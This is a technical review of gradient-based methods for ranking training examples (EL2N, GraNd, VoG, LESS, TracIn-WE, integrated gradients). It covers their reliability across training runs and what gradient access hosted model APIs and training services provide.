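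Dropping the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores slightly improved test accuracy when the scores were computed a few epochs into training and averaged over ten networks. Leaving out a small number of the highest-scoring examples also helped, and helped more when some labels were wrong. The top of the ranking therefore mixes useful hard examples with bad ones, as in rankings by VoG and loss curvature.

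The original 2021 version made a more surprising claim, that GraNd could pick out important examples before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that it could not. The reason is easiest to see in a linear softmax classifier, where the parameter gradient has the norm

$$\|\nabla_W L\| = \|p - y\|\,\|x\|$$

with $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the label, as in EL2N. Before training, the probabilities are all close to $1/C$ for $C$ classes, so $\|p-y\|$ is about $\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$ for every example, or 0.95 with ten classes. Only $\|x\|$ is left to tell the examples apart, and it measures how large an image's pixel values are.

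Deep networks behaved much the same way. Kirsch computed GraNd at initialisation on CIFAR-10 with three codebases, and in all of them it had a strong rank correlation with the input norm. Neither GraNd at initialisation nor the input norm beat random pruning, and in one codebase GraNd did worse than random.

The original result came from a bug in Flax, the software library used for the experiments. A request to load the checkpoint from step 0 loaded the *latest* checkpoint, because the code treated 0 as if no step had been given. The scores "at initialisation" therefore came from trained networks. Flax's developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite didn't know about it, and have since corrected their paper. The rest of the replication went well, with GraNd at epoch 20 working about as well as EL2N. Anyone who ranks examples by a gradient norm should still check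 how closely the ranking follows the norm of the input. This check takes almost no compute.

### LESS: choosing data for a target task

Influence scores are now most common in choosing data to fine-tune language models. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start with a large pool of instructions and answers and a handful of examples of a target skill. The aim is to find the 5% of the pool that would best teach that skill. The algorithm works as follows:

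1. Fine-tune the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and save a checkpoint after each. To save compute, train only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA).
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update $\Gamma(z)$ that each example $z$ in the pool would cause, compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, and store it.
3. Split the target task into subtasks, such as the subjects of an exam, and average the compressed gradients of the few examples in each.
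4. Score each pool example against each subtask by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, weighted by the learning rate and summed over checkpoints.
5. Give each example its highest score over all the subtasks, and keep the top 5%.

For a target example $z'$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z') = \sum_k \bar\eta_k\,\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_k(z'),\,\Gamma_k(z)\big)$$

LESS makes two changes to TracIn. It uses Adam's update for the pool example instead of the plain gradient, because language models normally train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using past gradients. It also uses a cosine instead of a dot product. The loss of an answer averages over its tokens, so long answers tend to have smaller gradients, and a dot product would strongly favour short ones.

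The cosine discards the size of the gradient, which is what GraNd measures. With plain gradients, every example would have a cosine of 1 with itself, so this version of the score can't rank examples by self-influence. It is best thought of as a similarity search, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) treats it as one of several ways to represent examples before comparing them by cosine.

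Llama-2-7B scored 50.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when trained on the 5% of a 270,000-example pool that LESS selected, compared with 46.5 when trained on a random 5% and 51.6 when trained on the whole pool. On TydiQA, which has reading questions in nine languages, it scored 56.2 with the selected data, 52.7 with the random data and 54.0 with the whole pool. Across three models and three benchmarks, LESS always beat random selection when it used the target model's own gradients, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and it beat the whole pool in five of the nine cases. Xia and colleagues also report that data selected with one model helps to train others.

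Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but the stored vectors can be reused for any number of target tasks, and each new selection takes less than a minute. The first step seems essential. Without it, the average score over the three benchmarks was 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the full method, although that version also had to use plain gradients because it had no record of Adam's past steps.

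### Format or content?

Xia and colleagues argue that LESS goes beyond surface cues and finds examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target. Their evidence is a Bengali question about a passage, for which two simpler methods picked Bengali examples from unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example of the same task. But examples of the same task often share a format too, so this case can't show whether the gradients reflect the task or the format.

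In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated task from format by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading, arithmetic, science and predicting the output of code. The formats fell into three classes: two kinds of yes-or-no judgement, four kinds of multiple choice with different option labels, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. This made 35 datasets, so two datasets could have the same task but different formats, or the reverse.

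For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to the model's weights. They left out the tables that convert words to and from numbers, so that shared vocabulary couldn't raise the similarity directly. They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples from datasets $A$ and $B$, and corrected for noise by dividing by how similar each dataset's examples are to one another:

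$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Different benchmarks in the same format had a corrected similarity of about 0.4, while the same benchmark in formats from different classes had a similarity of about 0, no higher than for pairs with nothing in common. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early in pre-training to the end of fine-tuning.

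Kim and colleagues then examined the selections that Xia and colleagues had released. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, but this was a rise from only 0.9% to about 3%. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the MMLU selection. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, as in the pool, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA.

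I think these results rule out the simple reading that similar gradients mean similar skills, but gradients may still contain information about content. The measure averages over all pairs from two datasets, while LESS keeps only the top 5% of a pool, and its ranking of examples with the same format could still depend on the task. Matching the format may also be part of why LESS helps. Kim and colleagues accept that matching the format often improves benchmark scores, and they dispute the interpretation of LESS rather than its gains.

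Another experiment suggests that gradients contain fairly specific information about the answer. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, paraphrased 988 training examples and tried to match each paraphrase to its original among five similarly worded candidates. Matching by the cosine between full gradients was correct 99.3% of the time. When they kept the paraphrased question but had the model write a new answer, accuracy fell to 21.8%, against 20% for guessing. The gradient seems to depend far more on the answer's text than on the question, which would also explain why the same question in two formats gives unrelated gradients.

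A simple precaution is to select examples within each format separately, just as VoG rescales its scores within each class. Format would then no longer determine which examples rank highest, though none of these studies tested whether this leads to better models.

### Gradients at the embedding layer

Two methods for text are easy to confuse with input-gradient scores because they use gradients at the embedding layer. TracIn-WE, from Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, is a measure of influence. It differentiates the loss with respect to the weights of the embedding layer, a table with one row $W_v$ for each word $v$. If $e_t$ is the embedding at position $t$ of a text, then

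$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_v} = \sum_{t\,:\,\text{word } t \,=\, v}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t}$$

Each term on the right is an input gradient, so for this one layer the parameter gradient is just a sum of input gradients. What makes TracIn-WE a measure of influence is the next step, which multiplies the gradients of two examples:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,z') = \sum_k \eta_k \sum_{v \,\in\, z \,\cap\, z'} \frac{\partial L_k(z)}{\partial W_v}\cdot\frac{\partial L_k(z')}{\partial W_v}$$

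The inner sum covers only words that occur in both texts, because a word missing from a text has a gradient of zero there. One can therefore see which words account for the influence.

Yeh and colleagues chose the first layer because many examples get large scores from the last layer without having changed the model much. Other methods often use the last layer to save compute, but nearly every example uses that layer's weights, so the examples push the weights in opposite directions and much of the effect cancels out. On three text-classification tasks, removing the examples that TracIn-WE ranked highest and retraining changed predictions 4 to 10 times as much as doing the same with methods restricted to the last layer. Texts with no words in common can still get a score, because models usually add the same start and end markers to every text.

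GrADS (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Learn More, Forget Less*) scores each example without comparing it with another, so it doesn't measure influence in this sense. After one epoch of fine-tuning, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input token embeddings, which is an ordinary input gradient, and with respect to the model's output probabilities. It then averages each gradient over tokens and adds the two results. The gradients have different dimensions, so this only works if each is first reduced to a number, presumably its norm.

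Liu and colleagues call the result "integrated gradients", meaning only that it combines two gradients. GrADS has no baseline or path, and its scores have no completeness property. The second gradient doesn't need backpropagation. For the usual loss, $-\log p$, the derivative with respect to the correct token's probability is $-1/p$, so the probability alone is enough to compute it.

GrADS also estimates how common each score is in the dataset and keeps the examples with the most common scores, rather than the highest. The theory is that very low scores belong to trivial examples and very high scores to noisy or confusing ones. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-7B on half of a set of medical questions and used BLEU to measure how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. The BLEU score was 5.37 when GrADS chose the half, 5.13 with LESS and 3.55 with random selection, compared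 with 3.81 for training on the whole set. Selecting by perplexity, which is computed from the loss without gradients, gave 4.87, so it achieved nearly three quarters of GrADS's gain over random selection.

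## How far can a gradient-based ranking be trusted?

A gradient-based ranking is more reliable for groups of examples than for individual ones. Retraining the same network from a different random start moves many examples by thousands of places. Even a stable ranking may reflect what the images look like, or an arbitrary detail of how the network computes its predictions, rather than how hard the examples are to learn.

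### Training the network again

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, 40 times on CIFAR-10. They computed eight difficulty scores, including VoG, GraNd and EL2N, and averaged each score over sets of five runs. Between two such sets, the median example's rank differed by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. The median difference between unrelated rankings would be about 29%, so the two rankings largely agree. But an auditor who can check only the top 500 images may get quite a different list from each set of runs.

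The split of the dataset into an easier and a harder half was also unstable. Between 5% and 20% of the images switched halves, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Hard examples' scores generally vary more from run to run, but easy examples' scores lie so close together that a small change can reorder them.

Agarwal and colleagues report that VoG is far more stable than this. They computed it for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in ten networks with different random starts. The standard deviation of an image's score across the networks averaged $3.81 \times 10^{-9}$, which they call negligible. The average was $9.6 \times 10^{-6}$ for CIFAR-100, and $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ for CIFAR-10 networks trained with five different batch sizes.

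A small deviation doesn't show that the order is stable, because its size depends on the units. If you record pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and rescale the first layer to match, every input gradient becomes 255 times smaller. So do the VoG scores and their deviations, but the ranking stays exactly the same. What matters is how the deviation compares with the differences between examples. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines a score's reliability as the share of those differences that would reappear if someone retrained the network with a new random seed. In terms of variances,

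$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{examples}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{examples}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

Suppose each example's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The reliability is then 0.99 if the examples' average scores have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.2 if that standard deviation is 0.05.

Agarwal and colleagues don't report the spread between examples alongside these deviations. In their experiment with shuffled labels, VoG scores had standard deviations of about 0.5. If the reported deviations between networks were on that scale, separately trained networks would have to agree on each image's score to about eight decimal places. That isn't credible, so those deviations were probably measured on a different scale. Kwok and colleagues found that every score they studied, including VoG, ranked most examples inconsistently.

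Agarwal and colleagues also trained five networks and found that all five had similar error rates at each level of VoG. This is good evidence that high-VoG images are harder as a group. It doesn't show that the same images have high VoG each time, since two networks could have different images in the top tenth and still have the same error rate there.

Scores computed over many epochs seem to vary less between runs than scores computed at a single point in training. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) compares rankings from individual runs with the ranking by the average of five runs. EL2N had a relatively low rank correlation with its average, while a new score based on the first 30 epochs reached about 0.95. Each run is apparently included in the average, which inflates these correlations. Even pure noise would reach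 about $\sqrt{1/5} = 0.45$. By the same reasoning, 0.95 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between two separate runs, which is still high.

Agreement between two scores can also be misleading. *Measured or Real?* correlates EL2N with a measure of how much the label's probability fluctuates during training, using about 500 images in each CIFAR-100 class. Noise normally weakens a correlation, and the textbook correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. Here the correction gave impossible correlations, probably because it assumes the two scores have unrelated errors, whereas scores from the same training run share that run's random variation. Kwok and colleagues found that GraNd from one run predicted EL2N from the same run better than GraNd averaged over many runs did. If two scores from one run both flag an image, the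 second is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Some instability comes from measurement rather than training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studies difficulty labels for reinforcement learning problems, which depend on how many of a model's sampled answers are correct. With 32 answers per problem, two evaluations of the same model produced about 81% as much disagreement as appeared between separately trained models. VoG has no such sampling noise, because the same checkpoints give the same gradients, apart from rounding. Loss curvature estimates do have sampling noise, because they use random vectors. A good first check on an unstable curvature ranking is to recompute it on the same checkpoints with new vectors, which takes much less compute than training another network.

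### How much the scores have in common

Most difficulty scores rank examples in broadly the same way. Kwok and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of measurements. One pattern, to which all the scores contributed almost equally, explained about 85% of the variation, and they interpret it as a common notion of difficulty. Four scores, including VoG, also each had a separate pattern of variation, and these four patterns together explained about 10%.

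Nearly any two difficulty scores correlate, so a new score's correlation with an established one is weak evidence for the new score. Combining scores doesn't remove the noise. When Kwok and colleagues ranked examples by the pattern the scores shared, the ranking was about as unstable as one based on a typical single score.

Scores could still differ in how well they find label errors, despite the 85%. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so even an excellent ability to separate them from hard but correct examples would account for very little of the variation across the dataset. The large gap between AUM and GraNd in *LiLAW*, where half the labels were wrong, suggests that such differences can matter a lot.

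Rankings also depend on the architecture. Kwok and colleagues looked for the images whose scores differed most clearly between types of network. For most types of score, a simple classifier given the scores of just eight such images could perfectly distinguish VGG-16 from ResNet-20 networks on runs it hadn't seen before. With the eight least sensitive images, it did no better than chance. The differences are therefore consistent, though not necessarily large. Kwok and colleagues advise caution in comparing scores from different models, because most examples' scores depend on the model.

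### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

A ranking by logit gradients can change even when the model's predictions don't. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the probabilities.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of class, while heatmaps based on probabilities didn't change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two ordinary training runs could in principle produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients.

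A function $g$ that stays the same throughout training doesn't affect VoG, because it adds the same amount to a pixel's gradient at every checkpoint and so leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If $g$ changes between checkpoints, VoG counts that change as difficulty, even though it doesn't affect any prediction.

Ordinary training probably keeps the shared function small. Any set of logits can be split into their mean, which the probabilities leave free, and each logit's distance from the mean, which the probabilities determine. In most classifiers the last layer computes $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the layer below. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h(x)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The $p_k$ and the $y_k$ both add up to 1, so

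$$\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \Big(\sum_k p_k - \sum_k y_k\Big)\,h(x) = 0$$

A step of gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the $w_k$ unchanged. The mean logit's weights stay at their small random starting values, or shrink under weight decay, while the weights that separate the classes can grow. This calculation doesn't cover optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, or a network that someone has altered on purpose. Subtracting the mean logit before differentiating removes the problem in those cases too, and still takes only one backward pass.

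Another option is to differentiate the log-probability of the label. This gives the loss gradient with its sign reversed, so neither gradient depends on $g$. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that a model's behaviour doesn't fully determine its loss gradients either. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but can change each derivative by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a derivative can change by 1. Ranking by the loss itself is much more robust, because any two examples whose losses differ by more than $2\epsilon$ keep their order.

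The ripple is artificial, but a related problem arises in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise from training can easily dominate the small loss gradients of examples the network classifies confidently. Once a network has fitted its training set, it is confident about most of the examples, so their order in a ranking by loss gradients may be mostly noise.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding logit gradients for interpretability, or using networks trained with a penalty on gradient size. In their CIFAR-100 tests, gradients from such a network were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying the pixels the ordinary network did not need. The penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. They suggest that logit gradients partly reflect which images are typical of a class. If so, a score built on these gradients may partly measure how unusual an image is, even when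 the network classifies it easily.

### Tests designed for saliency maps

Researchers have tested saliency maps much more thoroughly than rankings of examples, and only some of their conclusions apply to both.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another they trained a network on randomly permuted labels until it fitted more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes, it can't explain anything the network learned.

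Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the object remained visible because each attribution includes the pixel's own value as a factor.

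A method can pass these tests and still be useless for ranking examples. In a linear model, randomising the weights completely changes the gradient, but each example still gets the same score as every other. A method that fails the tests may still be useful, because Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to lie between −1 and 1, which removes differences in magnitude that a ranking could use.

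The idea behind the tests applies to example rankings better than the results do. One can compute an example score in an untrained network, or in one trained on permuted labels, and check how closely the new ranking matches the original. If the two are nearly the same, the score reflects the images and not what the network learned about their labels, as Kirsch found for GraNd scores computed before training. VoG needs this check because images with high scores tend to have cluttered backgrounds, and clutter might raise the score whatever the labels are. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels, but they didn't compare the resulting ranking with the original.

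Such results also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the randomisation test on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so the test did not favour either method. A randomisation test of a ranking would also need to be run on more than one dataset.

Problems with the baseline of integrated gradients also affect any ranking built on them. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions on the same images, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are the same, but their integrated gradients differ if both use a baseline of zero, because zero is black for the first network and white for the second.

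This can change the ranking in the logistic model with weights (1, 2). With the baseline at zero, the absolute integrated gradients add up to 4 for A, 0.5 for B, 4 for C and 8.5 for D. If we record every feature as 2 higher and adjust the model's constant term so that no prediction changes, the sums become 10, 6.5, 2 and 6.5 with the baseline still at zero. D drops from first place to a tie for second, and A becomes first. Using the same physical reference point in both cases, such as a black image, avoids the discrepancy.

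### An impossibility theorem and its reach

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular attribution method. The result concerns using a feature's attribution to infer how the model responds when that feature changes near the current input. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

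The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second. Under these conditions, no test based on the attribution can beat random guessing for every model in the class.

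To see why, suppose two models each take one feature, $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 1$, then falls to 1 at $x = 2$. By completeness, the integrated gradient is 1 for both. But if these trends continue past $x = 2$, a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

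This theorem is a worst-case result, so attributions may still work for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, give the correct answer for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, they suggest evaluating the model repeatedly at nearby inputs.

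Most rankings of examples are outside the theorem's scope. VoG and loss curvature use plain gradients, which aren't complete, and whether an example is hard or mislabelled is a different question from how one feature affects the output locally. The theorem does matter when someone ranks images by how much a model relies on a particular feature. For example, an auditor might sort X-rays by the integrated gradients on a hospital's watermark to find the predictions that depend on it. A high attribution doesn't guarantee that changing the watermark would change the prediction. Altering the watermark and rerunning the model is a more direct test.

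In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted from others. If two features carry the same information, one network may rely on the first and another on the second, which reverses their order in a feature ranking. This argument doesn't directly apply to rankings of examples, because a score that adds up absolute values over all the features could be the same for both networks.

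### What a high score means

An example can rank high because its label is wrong, because it is rare or ambiguous, or because it belongs to none of the classes. Even a perfectly repeatable score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, separate several of these cases by comparing how a network processes an example when it is in the training set and when it is held out. At each layer, they find the 30 training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the example's and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer.

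The study trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 90% of the training images, so each image was held out about 25 times. Averaging an image's depth separately over the networks that trained on it and those that didn't gives four extreme types. The last column of the table lists a suggested response to each.

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Typical examples | Possible response |
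|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ordinary members of the class | Keep; some may be redundant |
| Low | High | Wrong labels, and images that look like another class | Check the label |
| High | Low | Images that resemble both their own class and another | Keep, or allow more than one label |
| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of object | Remove if unusable; otherwise collect more |

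Among pictures labelled "bird", small garden birds were easy, and birds flying against a blue sky looked like aeroplanes to the network. Ostriches were hard to recognise unless the network had trained on them with their label. The third type seems to be a real category rather than an arbitrary region of the graph. For its 100 most extreme examples, the vote at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time, while the network's final answer was right 25% of the time.

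Training 250 networks is impractical for most datasets, but the predictions of a few networks trained without an example provide much of the same information. Baldock and colleagues found that networks agree more on held-out examples with a low prediction depth. Suppose an image labelled "bird" has a high VoG score. If five networks trained without it all predict "aeroplane", the label is worth checking. If they predict four different classes, the image is probably ambiguous or rare. If all five predict "bird", the label is probably right, and the high score has some other cause.

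Images that belong to none of the classes don't fit this scheme well. Networks may disagree about them, or confidently agree on a wrong class, as they often do for the images in ImageNet-O. A person reviewing the images can label them correctly if the possible labels include "none of these".

An auditor could limit the check to the top of the ranking by holding out the highest-ranked 5% of the dataset, training a few networks on the rest and comparing their predictions with the labels. But if every ostrich is in the top 5% and the auditor holds out all of those images at once, the networks never see an ostrich and may confidently label ostriches as something else. Dividing the top 5% at random into several parts and holding out one part at a time leaves most of the ostriches in each training set.

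## What does a hosted model let its user compute?

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users send it inputs and get outputs back, so they can compute scores that depend only on those outputs, such as the loss, but they can't run the backward pass that an exact gradient requires.

### Where the chain rule breaks

In the three-layer network with one unit per layer, the input gradient was the product $w_3 f'(z_2)\,w_2 f'(z_1)\,w_1$. The server computes $z_1$ and $z_2$ to get the output $S$ but returns only $S$, so the user knows $x$ and $S$ but none of the five factors.

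If a classifier returns its probabilities, the user can subtract the label from them to get the first factor of the loss gradient, which is enough to compute the EL2N score. Computing the other factor, the input gradients of the logits, requires the weights.

Logistic models with weights (1, 2) and (1, 100) both give example B = (0.5, 0) a probability of 0.62, because B's second feature is zero. The loss gradient at B has a norm of 0.84 in the first model and 37.8 in the second, so the output at B isn't enough to determine the gradient. A second query at (0.5, 0.01) reveals the difference, since the logit is 0.52 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. Methods for estimating gradients from queries use nearby points in this way.

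But a user can't always submit a nearby point. Most image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Garg and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.001 to measure loss curvature. If a user saved that altered image in such a file, rounding would turn it back into the original.

Text is even harder because the user sends words, and the server converts them into tokens and looks up the embeddings. The smallest change the user can make is to swap one token for another, which may alter the meaning of the sentence. Integrated gradients require the model's response at points between an all-zero embedding and the real one, and those points generally don't correspond to any token.

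Some services for open models accept embeddings. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes Petals, a network of volunteers' computers that each run part of a large model. The user's machine looks up the embeddings and sends them instead of text, so a user could in principle alter them slightly before sending them.

### What each level of access adds

*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three forms of black-box access to a classifier: its decision, its loss on the correct label, and its full response for all classes. Language model interfaces often provide a level of access between these forms.

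If the hosted model returns only text, the user can check whether its answer matches the label. This gives each example one of two scores, so thousands of examples tie. If the model samples its answers at random, asking the same question repeatedly gives a finer score. For example, if the labelled answer appears in 30 of 100 replies, its estimated probability is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.05.

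Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. When the label is a single token on that list, the loss is the negative of its log-probability. When the label isn't on a list of 20, its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's, which is at most 1/20, so its loss is at least $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. This bound is enough to flag the example, but not to rank it against others whose labels are also missing. Wrong labels are especially likely to be missing, so the ranking is least precise for the examples an auditor would check first.

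Longer target texts pose a further problem because the loss on a training example requires log-probabilities for the text in the dataset, while the interface returns them for the text the model writes.

A user who receives the full class probabilities can compute the loss, EL2N and the differences between logits, because $\log p_y - \log p_k = z_y - z_k$. The user can't compute VoG, even from the exact probabilities at every input, because VoG requires the gradient of a single logit and the probabilities don't determine any single logit.

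A fine-tuning service trains a copy of the model on examples the user uploads. The user can train one copy with an example and another without it, and compare their outputs. This directly measures the example's influence, but only on the fine-tuning.

### What the interfaces return

As of September 2026, OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities as data that a user can request with a model's output text. The reasoning tokens that some models generate before they answer are available only in encrypted form, for reuse in later requests.

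Developers' reports on OpenAI's forum, which are not company statements, suggest that support for log-probabilities is patchy. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a developer wanted log-probabilities as a measure of confidence in classification labels, which is close to what an auditor would want. The developer had to turn reasoning off because the interface didn't support log-probabilities for reasoning output. Even then, the list of log-probabilities was empty whenever the developer used Structured Outputs, an option that forces the reply into a fixed format.

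Support for log-probabilities also varies between related models. With reasoning turned off, a request for 20 log-probabilities worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini, according to a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. A similar request worked on the older GPT-4.1 nano in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. Testing a few examples with the exact model and settings would show whether they support this method before ranking a whole dataset.

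A ranking made with reasoning turned off may not hold with it turned on, because an example that is hard without reasoning may be easy with it. Log-probabilities for the final answer with reasoning turned on wouldn't fully solve this, because they depend on the reasoning the model happened to sample, while the overall probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced.

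The undated forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* includes an error message from Google's Gemini interface rejecting a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model is old, so the thread is weak evidence about the current interface.

### Services that run the backward pass

Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for training language models, computes gradients on its servers but doesn't appear to return them. The company said in October 2025 that Tinker's `forward_backward` command accumulates gradients on a batch of data. As of April 2026, its *Loss Functions* describes the command's output as a set of tensors from the loss function, which can include each token's log-probability. That description doesn't mention gradients.

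Users can also write their own loss functions. In Thinking Machines' *API Reference*, as of December 2025, such a function receives log-probabilities and returns a loss and some metrics. Fireworks AI, which supports the same command on its own servers, explained in March 2026 how the work is divided:

1. The server runs the forward pass and sends the log-probability of each token to the user's machine.
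2. The user's machine computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each log-probability.
3. The user's machine sends these derivatives to the server, which runs the backward pass through the model.

The chain rule therefore splits at the model's output, as it does for the classifier above. The user sends derivatives to the provider, and the provider sends none back. According to their documentation, neither service gives its users input gradients or parameter gradients.

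These services still offer more than an ordinary chat interface. As of April 2026, Fireworks AI documents a forward pass that returns log-probabilities for text the user supplies, which gives the loss on a whole target text. Users can also measure a form of influence with training commands, without seeing a gradient. The user records the loss on example $z'$, takes one training step on example $z$, and records the loss on $z'$ again. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate $\eta$, the drop in loss is approximately one term of TracIn, or one term of self-influence if $z'$ and $z$ are the same example.

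Thinking Machines' example code, however, uses Adam, whose first step moves each weight by about $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. The fall in an example's own loss is therefore closer to $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values in its parameter gradient, and the ranking could differ from TracIn's. The user would also have to restore the same saved weights before testing each example, and the result would describe how training on the example would change the model now, not how it changed the model in the past.

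The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service for large open models, which many researchers can't run themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. Users write an experiment with the NNsight software library, and NDIF runs it inside the model's computation. It then sends back the values they ask to save. As of April 2026, NDIF hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models.

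It is unclear whether NDIF currently returns gradients. NNsight's developers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, list gradient computation among the things it can do, and explain that adding one option to the code sends an experiment to NDIF. A design drawing from NDIF shows a remote user requesting a gradient. NDIF's guide to NNsight includes code that saves the gradient of a layer's output, but doesn't say whether it works remotely. A third-party guide on Smithery says that remote execution doesn't support gradient access. The developers' paper is the better source, but it dates from 2024 and the software may have changed. Running the code from NDIF's guide remotely on a small model would show whether NDIF returns gradients.

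If remote gradients work, a user could get a text model's input gradient at the embedding layer and compute most of the scores in the earlier sections from it. This wouldn't extend to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which NDIF doesn't host. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could technically offer the same kind of access while keeping their weights secret, and mention that Anthropic has an internal system, Garçon, for inspecting large models remotely.

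Providers may still have reason to withhold gradients. In the logistic model, the input gradient of the logit is the weight vector, so a single gradient would reveal every weight except the constant term. A deep network would reveal far less per query, but a provider would have to consider what a user could learn from many queries.

### Which scores need what

| Score | What it needs | What outputs of the final model can supply |
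|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm | One input gradient per example | An estimate, if the user can submit slightly altered inputs |
| Integrated gradients | Input gradients at many points between the baseline and the input | The exact total, from two outputs; an estimate for each feature if the user can submit points on the path |
| VoG | Input gradients of a logit at several training checkpoints | Nothing that replaces the checkpoints |
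| Loss curvature | Several input gradients per example, preferably averaged over training | An estimate for the final model only |
| Influence | Parameter gradients, plus the Hessian for influence functions or checkpoints for TracIn | No direct calculation; a fine-tuning service allows tests by further training |

The estimates in the table also require the interface to return probabilities or the loss, because a small change in the input usually doesn't change the model's top answer.

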